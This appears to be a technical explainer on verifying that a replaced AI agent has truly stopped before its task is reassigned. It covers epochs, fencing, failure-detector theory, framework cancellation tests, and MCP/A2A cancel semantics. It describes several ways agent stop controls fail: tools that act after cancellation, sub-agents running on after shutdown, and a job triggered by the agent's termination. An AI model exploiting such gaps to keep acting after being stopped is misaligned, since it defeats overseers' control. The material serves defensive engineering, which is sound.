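# Confirming that a replaced AI agent has stopped acting before its work is reassigned

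## What it means for an agent to have stopped

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, changing databases, sending messages and moving money. Agents sometimes need replacing in the middle of a task because they crash, get stuck or stop responding. The controller, which is the person or program that assigns the work, then reassigns the task to a successor. If the old agent is still working, the two agents may undo or repeat each other's work. Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, have dealt with this problem for decades. Agents make it harder in some ways, because they start other programs and agents, hold access credentials, and often run on another company's machines.

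Take an invoice for $900. Agent A has the job of paying it. A sends a request to a payment service, and after that the controller hears nothing from A. The controller would like to give the invoice to agent B. Whether that is a good idea depends on what became of A's request:

| What became of A's request | The controller gives the invoice to B at once | The controller keeps waiting for A |
|---|---|---|
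| It got lost before it reached the service | one payment | no payment, ever |
| The service paid, and the reply got lost | two payments | one payment |
| It is still on its way | two payments, A's arriving second | one payment, late |

(This assumes that A never wakes up to try again, and that the service treats B's request as a new one.)

The controller sees the same silence in all three rows. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, note that the first two can end in identical timeouts, so the timeout alone can't distinguish them. They tested several policies on scripted requests and simulated suppliers. Trying the next supplier after every error produced duplicate effects in all 50 cases where the first supplier had acted but its reply timed out. A cautious policy, which stops whenever the outcome is unclear, produced no duplicates in those cases, but it left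 the job undone in all 50 cases where the first supplier had done nothing. These faults were injected deliberately, so the counts illustrate the tradeoff but don't measure how often it occurs.

Language models sometimes repeat an action that has already taken effect. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 5 send $200 to each of eight coworkers through a simulated payment app. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the app returned an error that didn't show whether it had. In one run the model looked up its past payments, found the $200 and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In another it sent the money again, and Alex got $400. Across 16 models, agents mishandled such errors in 49.7% of the runs that contained one. Of the mishandled runs, 41.3% ended in a duplicate effect, and in about half the app refused the repeat.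 Those agents had their own first attempt in memory, whereas B has no record of A's attempt unless the controller passes it on.

### What the controller can see

A language model on its own only writes text. The program around it sends the model its instructions, reads the reply and carries out the actions requested there. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program the harness, and many others call it the runtime. In A's case, the model writes a request to pay $900. The runtime checks whether A may do that and starts a tool, a small program that contacts the payment service. The tool presents a credential, such as an access token, to show that the request comes from someone with the right to spend the company's money. The payment service checks the credential and pays.

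These parts can be on different machines with different owners. A company that runs the runtime can list its processes, read its logs and shut it down if necessary, but it cannot see inside the payment service or the network between the runtime and that service.

When someone else hosts the runtime, the controller can see little more than a status word. Anthropic's *Session operations*, part of the documentation for its hosted agents, lists four statuses: idle, running, rescheduling and terminated. A session that completes its work becomes idle, not terminated. But a session can also be idle while a workflow run that belongs to it is still open, so "idle" does not mean that the work is done. The events that the controller receives add a little detail. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, a session that goes idle after an interrupt has the same stop reason as one whose agent finished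 its turn normally. The controller could not tell from that field alone whether A finished its turn or was interrupted.

After sending a background request to a model hosted by OpenAI, the controller polls its status until it changes from "queued" or "in_progress" to a final state. Users have reported problems with both kinds of status. Jha (2025), in *unexpected behavior in background responses api*, cancelled a job within a second, saw the status "cancelled", and a few minutes later saw "completed" with the full output. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Background mode requests stuck in ‘in_progress’ for 30+ minutes*, describes calls that normally took two or three minutes. These are individual complaints about text generation, and OpenAI may have fixed both faults since. Better evidence is hard to get. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured the stop controls of six open-source agent frameworks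 but excluded hosted platforms because outsiders can't instrument their runtimes.

### Why A might be silent

A may have crashed. Its process is gone and will send nothing more, though a request that it sent earlier travels on regardless.

A may be paused. An operating system can suspend a process and resume it an hour later, and the process then continues from the line where it left off. In Anthropic's system for hosted agents, a session that reaches its spending cap pauses, then resumes automatically when somebody raises or removes the cap. Suppose A reaches its cap on Monday just before it sends the payment, and B pays the invoice on Tuesday. If a colleague raises the cap on Thursday while tidying up the budgets, A will resume and pay the invoice a second time.

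A network partition may cut A off from the controller while both keep running, and A may still be able to reach the payment service. Some protocols require an agent in this position to pause. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes a design in which an agent node that cannot reach the central authority pauses its effects until it reconnects. This helps only if A's runtime detects the lost connection and follows the rule, and the controller cannot check either while the partition lasts.

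A's request can also be delayed in a queue or a retry loop for an unknown time, whether or not A is still running. Networks can deliver messages twice or out of order.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, design for all of this together: crashes at any instruction, messages that arrive late, repeatedly or out of order, and services that stay unreachable for an unbounded time. They also allow for the old agent being hostile, though the invoice goes wrong even when it isn't.

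### Effects, epochs and keys

An effect is a change that an agent makes outside itself, like a payment, a sent message or a database write. The commit point is the moment at which an effect happens, and definitions of it vary a little. Khan puts it where the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, such as the request that captures a payment. Zhu and Wang put it at the last permission check, after which the effect goes ahead without another decision about whether to allow it. If the payment service approves A's request at noon and the bank moves the money at five, Zhu and Wang's commit point is noon, and the transfer at five is part of the same effect. The last permission check is the more useful choice for handovers because it is the last moment at which a service can still turn A away.

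A late effect is one that occurs after the controller has started treating the old agent as stopped. Khan distinguishes "cancellation orphans", which occur after the controller has detected a cancellation, from "timeout zombies", which finish after the runtime has reported a timeout.

A and B may send identical-looking requests to pay the same supplier $900. To tell them apart, the controller numbers each period of ownership. This number, called an epoch, increases each time the task changes hands. A owns the invoice in epoch 7, and epoch 8 begins when B takes over.

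An idempotency key is an identifier that marks two requests as the same payment, so that the service makes the payment only once. If A and B both use the key "invoice-4471", B's request should be harmless even if A's went through. But Waghmare and Sufi note that a model can cause a second effect by requesting the same real-world action under a new key, and a new agent may well make up a new key. One supplier's record of keys also doesn't prevent a duplicate payment through a different supplier. And their own system matches past requests by the requester's identity as well as the key, so it would seem to treat B's request as new if B logged in under its own name and used A's key.

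### Four claims in one word

"A has stopped" can express any of these:

1. A's process has ended.
2. A, and anything acting for it, can obtain no new authority.
3. No further effect of A can land.
4. The controller knows every effect that A has had.

People slide from one to the next quite easily, and each can be true while the next is false.

Say the controller kills A's process and confirms that it is gone. Before it died, A had set up a nightly job to retry unpaid invoices. At two in the morning the job logs in with A's stored credential, gets a new access token and pays. The process has ended, and A's authority has just renewed itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a close relative, in which someone terminates a supervising agent and the sub-agents it launched run on unseen. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, has a nastier one: a program set to start a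 task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. There, killing the agent is what triggers the work. (Zhu and Wang's word for anything that can act later on an agent's authority is a carrier.)

Suppose the controller has also dealt with the nightly job, and the credential issuer will give no more credentials to A or its helpers. A's original request is still in a queue, carrying a token that was valid when A sent it. If the payment service checks only the token's signature and date, it will still accept the request when it arrives. Zhu and Wang produced this failure in a test. A worker had already scheduled an effect when the central ledger retired the worker's epoch. The ledger issued nothing more under that epoch, but the effect still went through. It failed only when the receiving end also refused the old epoch, a measure that engineers call a fence. The effects were inert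 records in a test program, so the test shows how this can happen but provides little evidence about any real payment service.

Suppose, finally, that the payment service does refuse every request from epoch 7, starting at noon. A can have no further effect there, but it may have paid at 11:59, and the refusal isn't evidence either way. An idempotency key alone doesn't settle the question either. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), which injected faults into agents' tool actions, found that suppressing duplicates "did not make outcomes knowable". Somebody has to ask the service, and the service has to keep a record that it can look up. In *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), for instance, a client that loses the reply after the commit doesn't know the outcome until it retries or queries by the request's identifier.

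The controller can trust an answer of "not paid" only once A's requests can no longer get through. If A's request is still in transit, the controller can look at noon, find no payment, and give the invoice to B, only for A's request to arrive at five past. In Lia and Roy Dipta's experiment, looking up past payments before retrying was the only policy that gave the right result in every case, because by then the payment had either gone through or failed for good.

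The four claims also need not be established in order. If the service refuses epoch 7 requests, A's process can keep running for a week and send the payment request every hour, but none of those requests will pay the supplier. This wastes computing time but doesn't put the invoice at risk.

### The guarantee, and whether it ever arrives

Before B starts, the controller needs the third claim to hold from a definite handover point, after which no effect authorised by A's ownership is accepted.

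"After" needs a clock, and the controller, A and the payment service don't share a reliable one. Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by using the order of entries in the service's own log. Write $b$ for the entry at which the payment service registers that epoch 7 is over, and $k \prec b$ for "$k$ comes before $b$ in that log". The guarantee is then

$$\text{for every accepted effect } k \text{ under epoch 7:}\quad k \prec b.$$

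If A's request and the handover notice are in transit at the same time, the order in which the service logs them determines whether the request counts as coming before or after the handover. A task that uses several services has a separate handover point at each one.

The formula allows A to pay just before $b$. If A does so and B pays just after, the supplier has $1,800 even though the guarantee has held. Preventing this also requires either reliable information about A's past effects or a key that makes B's payment count as a repeat of A's. The handover doesn't reverse anything A has already done, and Lu observes that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo an effect that has already reached somebody else's system.

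The guarantee is a safety property, a statement that some bad thing never happens. A single log entry anywhere after $b$ that records an accepted payment under epoch 7 would refute it. The requirement that the handover eventually takes place is a liveness property, a statement that some good thing eventually happens, and no finite amount of waiting can refute it. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A controller that never replaces an agent satisfies the safety property but leaves the invoice unpaid. One that always hands over after ten seconds of silence satisfies the liveness property but will eventually pay somebody twice.

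Most work on agents ensures safety first and lets liveness depend on circumstances. Khan's version of the guarantee is that no further effect of a run lands once the caller has observed the stop. It is one of four clauses, and he deliberately leaves liveness out of all of them. *When AI Agents Commit* allows a reservation to stay locked indefinitely when the outcome is uncertain, and accepts the loss of liveness. Zhu and Wang need nine assumptions to prove that their protocol never wrongly declares an agent's authority finished. They need two more to prove that it ever declares anything. These are roughly that every service eventually answers, and that the old agent left a finite amount of work, all of which eventually gets delivered, refused or expired. Until then, the verdict stays at "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a timeout does not upgrade it.

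For some services that may be permanent. Zhu and Wang show that an endpoint can never contribute to a positive verdict if it offers no sound way to query it, fence it, wait for an expiry or get a final receipt. If A sent its $900 request to a service like that, the controller can wait indefinitely, or somebody can call the supplier and ask whether the money has arrived. If it has, the matter is closed, but if it hasn't, A's request may still be in a queue somewhere.

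## Why silence does not show that an agent has stopped

If pauses and network delays can be arbitrarily long, no waiting period is long enough for a controller to safely treat a silent agent as dead. Two executions that look the same to the controller show why. In both, A holds the invoice and at noon sends its last heartbeat, a short message that means "still running".

- **Crash:** A's machine loses power just after noon. A has not sent the payment request and never will.
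- **Pause:** The operating system suspends A just after noon, before A has sent the payment request. It will resume A later.

The argument then goes like this:

1. The controller's decision can depend only on the messages it has received and on its own clock.
2. In the crash execution, nobody will pay the invoice unless the controller reassigns it. So any rule that gets the job done must reassign at some definite time, say 12:10.
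3. Up to 12:10, the controller receives the same messages in the pause execution, namely none. The same rule therefore reassigns at 12:10 there too.
4. B pays at 12:11. The operating system resumes A at 12:20, A sends its payment request, and the supplier gets a second $900.

A rule that waits longer and reassigns the work at three o'clock fails if A resumes at ten past three. Lengthening the wait covers longer pauses, but A could still pause for longer than any fixed wait and then resume.

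More checks of this kind don't help the controller tell a crash from a pause. If it pings A, it gets no reply in either execution. If it queries the payment service at 12:10, the service has no payment on record in either. A second monitor on another machine also receives nothing from A. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either, because a rule that reassigns the work by 12:10 with 99% probability in the crash execution does so with the same probability in the pause execution.

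Zhu and Wang prove a version of this in which A itself may be long dead. Their two worlds differ only inside a remote service that the controller can neither inspect nor fence. In one world the service holds nothing of A's, and in the other it holds a delayed callback that can still cause an effect. A verifier that declares A's authority finished is wrong in the second world, and one that never declares it finished misses the first. (Whether A had already paid before it went silent is a separate question, with an impossibility of its own.)

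### Failure detectors

Engineers call the component that makes these guesses a failure detector. It keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed, and it can later remove a process from the list. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes such detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that haven't crashed.

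For one controller $c$ watching one agent $A$, let $F(t)$ be the set of processes that have crashed by time $t$, and $H(c,t)$ the set that the controller suspects at time $t$. Completeness is then

$$A \text{ crashes} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t\ \forall t' \ge t:\ A \in H(c,t'),$$

and the strictest form of accuracy is

$$A \in H(c,t) \;\Rightarrow\; A \in F(t).$$

Either is trivial to achieve alone. A detector that suspects everybody all the time is complete, and one that never suspects anybody is accurate.

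With many processes watching each other, both properties come in several strengths. Completeness can require that every surviving process suspects the crashed one, or only that some survivor does. Chandra and Toueg show that this difference doesn't matter much, because the processes can send each other their lists. There are four kinds of accuracy, which makes eight classes of detector in total. These are the four with the stronger completeness ("surviving" here means that a process never crashes):

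| Class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Nobody suspects a process before it crashes |
| Strong | Nobody ever suspects one particular surviving process |
| Eventually perfect | From some time on, survivors don't suspect each other |
| Eventually strong | From some time on, no survivor suspects one particular surviving process |

A safe handover based on silence alone would need something close to the perfect detector in the first row. The two executions show why nobody can build one when delays have no bound. Completeness requires the controller to suspect A at some time in the crash execution. The controller sees the same silence in the pause execution, so it suspects A at the same time there, even though A hasn't crashed.

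A process counts as crashed here only if it never comes back. If an agent's runtime restarts it from saved state an hour later, the agent counts as slow.

Without any bounds on time, even the detector in the bottom row cannot be built. Chandra and Toueg show that such a detector could be used to solve consensus, the problem of getting several processes to agree on one value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved in 1985 that no deterministic algorithm can do this in a system without time bounds if even one process may crash. But real networks mostly do have bounds, even if nobody knows what they are, and this makes an eventually perfect detector easy to build. Whenever a heartbeat arrives from a suspected process, the detector stops suspecting that process and lengthens its timeout. After enough mistakes, the timeout exceeds the true bound and the detector no longer suspects processes that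 are still running.

### Eventually right is too late for a handover

A detector like that is good enough for consensus. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg (1996) proved in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus* that, if a majority of processes don't crash, the least informative detector that suffices only has to be eventually right about one surviving process, and can keep making mistakes about the other processes forever.

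A consensus algorithm can tolerate a failure detector that wrongly suspects working processes because no process acts on a suspicion alone. A decision needs the support of a majority, and any two majorities share at least one member, so a wrongly suspected leader and its replacement can't push through different values. False suspicions can delay a decision, and may prevent one if they never stop, but they can't make the processes decide on different values.

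A's payment doesn't need a vote, though; the payment service pays when A sends the request. If the controller wrongly suspects A at 12:10 and corrects itself at 12:20, B has already paid by then. "Eventually" allows any finite number of such mistakes, and each can cost $900.

The formal problem closest to the handover is mutual exclusion, in which only one process at a time may hold a resource. *Mutual Exclusion in Asynchronous Systems with Failure Detectors* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2005) identifies the weakest failure detector that solves this problem when the holder can crash but a majority of processes never do. This "trusting" detector keeps a list of processes it trusts to be alive. It may be slow to add a live process, and may never add one that crashed early, but it may remove a process only if that process has crashed. It is therefore strictly weaker than a perfect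 detector and strictly stronger than an eventually perfect one.

The proof that nothing weaker will do is worth knowing, because it applies almost directly to agents. Suppose some system can pass a lock on after its holder crashes, and never lets two processes hold the lock at once. Give A a lock that guards nothing, have A take it and never release it, and let B queue for it. If A crashes, B must get the lock eventually. As long as A is alive, B must not get it. So if B ever gets the lock, A has crashed. Any system that hands over safely without the old agent's cooperation is therefore also an infallible crash detector for agents that held the work. (Their processes can only exchange messages and consult the detector, so nobody in this model can kill A or refuse its requests.)

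The trusting detector is allowed mistakes about a process only before it first trusts that process, when a monitor can keep lengthening its timeout until the first reply arrives. In the algorithm that Delporte-Gallet and colleagues give, a process can't queue for the resource until enough others have confirmed that they trust it. This leniency doesn't help with the invoice, because A has been sending heartbeats all morning and the controller already trusts it, so the detector is no longer allowed any mistakes about A.

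Mutual exclusion is also a weaker requirement than a handover. It treats a crashed holder as gone, but agent A's payment request may still be in a queue after A crashes. Even a perfect failure detector would show only that A's process has ended.

### What a longer timeout buys

Suppose A sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the controller marks it as suspect after 30 seconds without one. A's runtime sends the heartbeats from the same loop that runs its tools, so a tool call that blocks the loop also blocks the heartbeats. At noon A sends a heartbeat and starts a 4-minute search through old invoices.

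The heartbeats due at 12:00:10, 12:00:20 and 12:00:30 don't arrive. The controller suspects A at 12:00:30 and gives the invoice to B, which pays it at 12:01. At 12:04 the search finishes, A sends a heartbeat, and the controller takes it off the list of suspects. A few seconds later A also pays the invoice, so it is paid twice without any crash or network fault.

A 5-minute timeout would have avoided this, but the controller would take longer to detect a real crash. Because a crash can come at any point in the 10 seconds after a heartbeat, detection would take between 4 minutes 50 seconds and 5 minutes, instead of between 20 and 30 seconds. A tool call that takes 6 minutes would still cause the same problem.

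How long should the timeout be, then? That depends on what waiting costs and how often live agents go silent. If $q$ is the probability that A crashes during a task, $w$ the cost of each minute's delay, $s(T)$ the probability that a live agent stays silent for longer than the timeout $T$, and $d$ the cost of a duplicate, the expected cost per task is roughly

$$q\,w\,T + s(T)\,d.$$

This calculation uses made-up numbers: a 1% chance of a crash, a cost of $1 per minute of delay, and a cost of $900 per duplicate. It pessimistically assumes that every false suspicion leads to a duplicate.

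| Timeout | Chance that a live agent is silent for longer | Cost of waiting | Cost of duplicates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2% | under $0.01 | $18.00 | about $18 |
| 5 minutes | 0.1% | $0.05 | $0.90 | $0.95 |
| 1 hour | 0.01% | $0.60 | $0.09 | $0.69 |
| 1 day | 0.001% | $14.40 | $0.01 | $14.41 |

With these numbers, a one-hour timeout is the best of the four. If a duplicate cost $900,000 instead, a day would be better. But the duplicate column never reaches zero, because $s(T)$ never does unless pauses are bounded. A longer timeout makes double payment rarer, which may well be enough for tasks where a duplicate costs little or can be reversed.

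The adaptive timeout in Chandra and Toueg grows by one clock tick after each false suspicion. With one-second ticks, the controller would need about 210 false suspicions to get from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. That's harmless if a suspicion only delays something, but here each one may cause a duplicate payment. Doubling the timeout after each mistake would reach 4 minutes in three or four mistakes, but that could still mean three or four invoices paid twice.

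A could also send its heartbeats from a separate thread so that a slow tool call doesn't interrupt them, which fixes the example above. But the heartbeats would then continue even if the agent were stuck in a loop, and they would still stop if the operating system suspended the whole process or the network failed.

### Assumptions that escape the argument

The argument holds only if the pause can outlast any wait, the controller does nothing but watch, and the payment service accepts A's late request. If any of these conditions fails, a safe handover becomes possible.

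The first way out is a bound on time. Say A sends a heartbeat every $h$ seconds, never stalls for longer than $\sigma$, and the network delivers every message within $\delta$. Then a silence longer than

$$h + \sigma + \delta$$

proves that A has crashed. With a 10-second interval, stalls of up to 4 minutes and a network delay of up to 5 seconds, that comes to 255 seconds. The same wait also covers any request that A sent just before crashing, provided that $\delta$ holds on the way to the payment service too and nothing queues or retries the request. The trouble is finding somebody who can promise $\sigma$. An agent paused at its spending cap, for instance, might not resume until Thursday.

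The bound can instead apply to A's permission, so A can stay paused for any length of time but can't pay after 12:05. This requires clocks the parties can rely on. Zhu and Wang accept an expiry as evidence only if there is an authenticated time source and stated limits on clock error and propagation delay.

If the controller can end A's process, it doesn't need to determine whether A had already crashed. Isis, a toolkit from the 1980s and 1990s for building fault-tolerant systems, used this approach. When its detector wrongly suspected a healthy process, Isis removed that process from all its groups, in effect forcing it to crash, so the detector appeared perfect to the application. Chandra and Toueg point out that every false suspicion destroys a working process, so timeouts have to be close to the worst case rather than the average. The version of Isis current at the time waited more than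 10 seconds.

The controller needs a route to A's machine that works when A itself doesn't respond. The operating system or the host has to confirm that A has stopped, since A's silence after a kill command doesn't show that the command worked. If a network partition cuts off the whole machine, the kill command may not arrive.

Finally, the payment service can reject A's requests. Before B starts, the controller notifies the service that epoch 7 is over and waits for confirmation. In the pause execution, A still resumes at 12:20 and sends its request, but the service rejects it. The controller never determines which of the two executions it was in, but it needed a response only from the payment service, which was responding throughout.

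## What stop commands in agent software do

So far the controller has only watched A or worked around it. It can also send A a stop command, and most agent frameworks have one. In most of them the command is a request, and whether anything stops depends on the code that A is running at the time. Programmers call this cooperative cancellation. It goes like this:

1. The controller sends a cancel request to A's runtime.
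2. The runtime marks A's run as cancelled and starts no new steps in it.
3. Code that is already running stops if it checks for the mark, or if it reaches a point where the runtime can interrupt it. Otherwise it runs to the end.

The controller often gets its confirmation after step 2, when the payment tool may be anywhere in its work.

Programmers choose safe places for code to stop because stopping it at an arbitrary instruction can leave a file half written or a lock never released. Code without any such places can't stop early.

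### How a tool outlives its cancellation

Many agent frameworks are written in Python and use its asyncio library, which runs many tasks on one thread by switching between them whenever one has to wait. To cancel a task, asyncio raises an error inside it at the point where it is waiting, so a task waiting for a search result ends there.

A tool written as an ordinary blocking function would hold up every other task on the thread while it waited for the network, so frameworks run such tools on a separate worker thread while a small task on the original thread waits for the result. When the controller cancels A, the cancellation error ends the small task. The worker thread keeps running, and Python has no supported way to kill a thread from outside.

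| Time | What the controller sees | What A's worker thread is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A is running | looking up the supplier's bank details |
| 12:00:02 | it cancels A and gets "cancelled" | still looking them up |
| 12:00:03 | it gives the invoice to B | still looking them up |
| 12:00:04 | B pays $900 | still looking them up |
| 12:00:05 | nothing new from A | paying $900 |

If a tool is written so that asyncio can interrupt it, cancellation can prevent a payment request only before the tool sends it. After that, cancellation stops the tool from waiting for a reply, but the payment service still has the request.

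A runtime could instead wait for the worker thread to finish before reporting the run as cancelled. The report would then be reliable for that thread, but the controller would have to wait until the tool finished. If the tool hung, the controller would get no report.

### Six frameworks under test

In a July 2026 preprint, Khan measured how many frameworks get this right. His tests use no language model. Each is a short program that sets up the smallest workflow in which a particular stop control could fail, with plain functions as the agent's steps. One function stands in for a tool with an outside effect, and it writes a line to a log at its commit point.

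He defined what would count as a violation before running each test. For cancellations and timeouts, a violation occurs if the line appears in the log after the caller receives the report of the stop. Each test therefore has a yes-or-no result, and every result was the same in at least three separate environments. Leaving out the model makes sense because the question is what the framework does with a tool call once it has one, and a model would only add randomness.

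He chose the six frameworks to cover different internal designs, not for their popularity:

| Framework | Cancel, blocking tool on a worker thread | Cancel, interruptible tool | Deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | late effect | no late effect | late effect* |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | late effect | no result | no late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | late effect | no late effect | late effect* |
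| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | late effect | no late effect | no late effect for interruptible tools; rejects a timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | late effect | no result | error arrives only after the effect |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | not applicable | late effect | late effect |

(*These two have no timeout setting of their own for a run, so the test used a deadline in the surrounding program.)

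In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread still took effect after the stop command. The three frameworks with results for interruptible tools stopped those tools cleanly. In LangGraph.js, which runs on Node, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, even the interruptible tool took effect after the framework had acknowledged the abort. JavaScript code waits for results through objects called promises, which outside code can't interrupt.

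The same stop command can work or fail depending on how the tool was written and in which language, and the controller usually has no information about either.

The frameworks differ most on timeouts. OpenAI's kit raises an error as soon as a developer tries to set a timeout on a blocking tool, before anything runs. This inconveniences the developer but prevents a timeout that couldn't stop the tool. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the work is finished, and only then reports a timeout. This doesn't violate the strict rule, because the effect comes before the report. But if the controller took "timed out" to mean "not paid" and gave the job to B, B could pay the invoice again.

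### Pausing and resuming

A controller that isn't sure about A might pause it first. Every framework in the table except CrewAI can pause a run until a human approves an action. In those five frameworks, the pause blocked the action that needed approval but not another action in the same step. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 effects due in the same step as the pause still happened during the pause, and none of the 331 due in later steps did.

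This matters only if the agent issues both actions together. On tasks chosen because they tend to provoke that behavior, four live models issued both together in 215 of 1,200 runs, and in all 215 the effect went through during the pause. On an independent benchmark, the models tested mostly took such actions one at a time.

When a paused run resumes, LangGraph, in both languages, restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so any effect that came before the pause in that step happens again. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's kit record completed work and don't repeat it. This matters in a handover because the quickest way to start B is from A's saved state. If A had paid the invoice early in a LangGraph step that then paused for approval, B would pay it again.

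### A contrast with Temporal

One response is to move the agent onto a durable-execution engine, which records every completed step so that a workflow can survive crashes. Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal (server 1.31.2, Python kit 1.30.0), which he describes as the engine people most often suggest. He turned off automatic retries so that they couldn't produce duplicates.

Temporal solved the problem of resuming a workflow. After a worker was shut down, a new one rebuilt the workflow from its history without repeating an effect that had already happened.

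Temporal calls a unit of work with outside effects an activity, and a running activity can detect a cancellation only by sending heartbeats to the server. A blocking activity without heartbeats carried out its effect after the caller had received the cancellation error. The same activity with heartbeats detected the cancellation and did not carry out its effect. An activity that ran past its deadline also carried out its effect after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the activity's completion even though it had already timed out. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours.

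Heartbeats also leave a gap in which a cancelled activity can still act. Suppose an activity sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, most recently at 12:00:00. The controller cancels it at 12:00:01, but the activity would not receive the cancellation until its next heartbeat at 12:00:10, and it makes the payment at 12:00:04. Checking for cancellation immediately before the payment shrinks the gap to milliseconds, but the cancellation can still arrive between the check and the payment.

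### Thirteen public reports

To see whether these failures happen outside test programs, Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers. He found 13 reports that he counts as direct examples: five about parallel actions and approval pauses, six about repeated work on resuming, and two about cancellation. One of the two describes a part of a LangGraph workflow that carried on after the cancellation error. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. (LlamaIndex passed his own timeout test, so the small test evidently doesn't cover every case, or the versions differ.)

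The 13 reports show that users run into these problems, but not how often, because nobody knows how many runs went fine and most of the reports come from LangGraph, which has the largest tracker. Not all of them describe damage. The five reports about approval pauses describe a related fault, in which the framework mishandled several approvals pending at once. None of the five mentions an action that went through while somebody was deciding.

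He also reported a fault in LangGraph himself, separate from the 13. If the program crashes while saving its progress, the same step may run again on one machine and not on another, even if it crashes at the same point on both. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect.

These findings all come from a preprint by one independent researcher. He also proposes a remedy, an external gate called SoundGate, so he has some interest in finding fault with the frameworks. But his tests are easy to check because they are small, available online, and run without a paid model. The more serious limitation is that the late effects he recorded were lines in a log inside the same program, which is very different from an external action such as a bank transfer. The tests show that these late effects can happen in the versions he tested, and the frameworks have since released newer ones.

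### What the protocols promise

An agent often uses tools and other agents that run elsewhere, and a stop command has to cross a network to reach them. Two open standards cover most of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools hosted by other programs, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets out the current MCP rules, under which a server that receives a cancellation *should* stop processing the request. "Should" here means a strong recommendation, whereas "must" would make it a duty. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it, or can't cancel it. The rules therefore allow a payment tool that can't stop halfway to complete the payment after receiving a cancellation.

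The server should also send no response to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives anyway. This works well for a weather lookup, but if A's payment of the invoice went through just before the cancellation arrived, A's runtime either never gets the reply "paid" or discards it. A controller planning a handover would do better to keep such replies, despite the recommendation to ignore them.

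When a client is waiting for a response over HTTP, the server must treat a closed or lost connection as a cancellation of the request. A network fault between A's runtime and the payment tool can therefore cancel a call that nobody asked to cancel, and A's runtime can't determine from the broken connection whether the tool had already paid.

The order of messages causes trouble as well. In the Model Context Protocol kit for the Ruby language, the client sends the cancellation as a separate message on its own connection, and it may overtake the request it refers to. Suppose A asks for the payment and then cancels it:

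1. The cancellation reaches the server first. The server has no record of such a request and ignores the cancellation.
2. The payment request arrives, and the server pays.
3. A's runtime reports a cancellation error, as it does regardless of which message arrives first.

The client and the server have both followed the rules.

MCP handles long jobs separately. The server returns a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress. In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), cancelling a task returned its final state. The Agentic AI Foundation says tasks moved into an optional extension with the July 2026 revision. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, as it stood shortly before that release, a server using the extension answers a cancellation with an empty acknowledgement and doesn't have to stop the work. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether the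 work has stopped. The task's status may stay at "working" or later change to "completed", and it may never become "cancelled".

The same text allows the client to delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A controller that is about to reassign the work shouldn't do that, because it needs the identifier to look up what happened to the task.

Similarly, under version 1.0.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server attempts to cancel the task and returns its updated state, but success is not guaranteed. Repeating the command is harmless, but the second attempt may produce a "task not found" error if the server has already cancelled the task and deleted its record. If the reply to the first attempt was lost, the controller can't learn anything about the invoice from that error. It also can't inspect the agent's memory or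 tools, because A2A lets agents work together without revealing these to each other.

In Agno, another agent framework, cancelling a task over A2A returns the state "canceled", but Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* says this "does not prove that an active worker has already stopped". Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its own A2A cancel call, tells callers to expect no more updates about the task, but a controller would also receive no updates after a crash.

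### Stopping one agent or all of them

A stop command can also succeed completely and still cover too little. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) compared how the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph perform when one agent has produced bad data that other agents may already have read. They ran the same scripted workflows on both systems, raised an alert, applied one of the controls, and checked whether any harmful effect happened afterwards.

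| Control | Runs without a harmful effect after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A: block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block the bad data and resume | 6 of 18 | no median given |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |

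When cancelling the faulty A2A agent failed, it failed because other agents had already read its output and acted on it. Cancelling everything prevented that but threw away all the healthy work at risk. Going back to a checkpoint looks like a reasonable compromise until one counts what the system did twice: it ran 111 tasks again and repeated 25 actions in the outside world. If those actions had been payments, 25 suppliers could have been paid double. (Their own system, Airlock, tracks which agents read the bad data and stops only what that data reached.)

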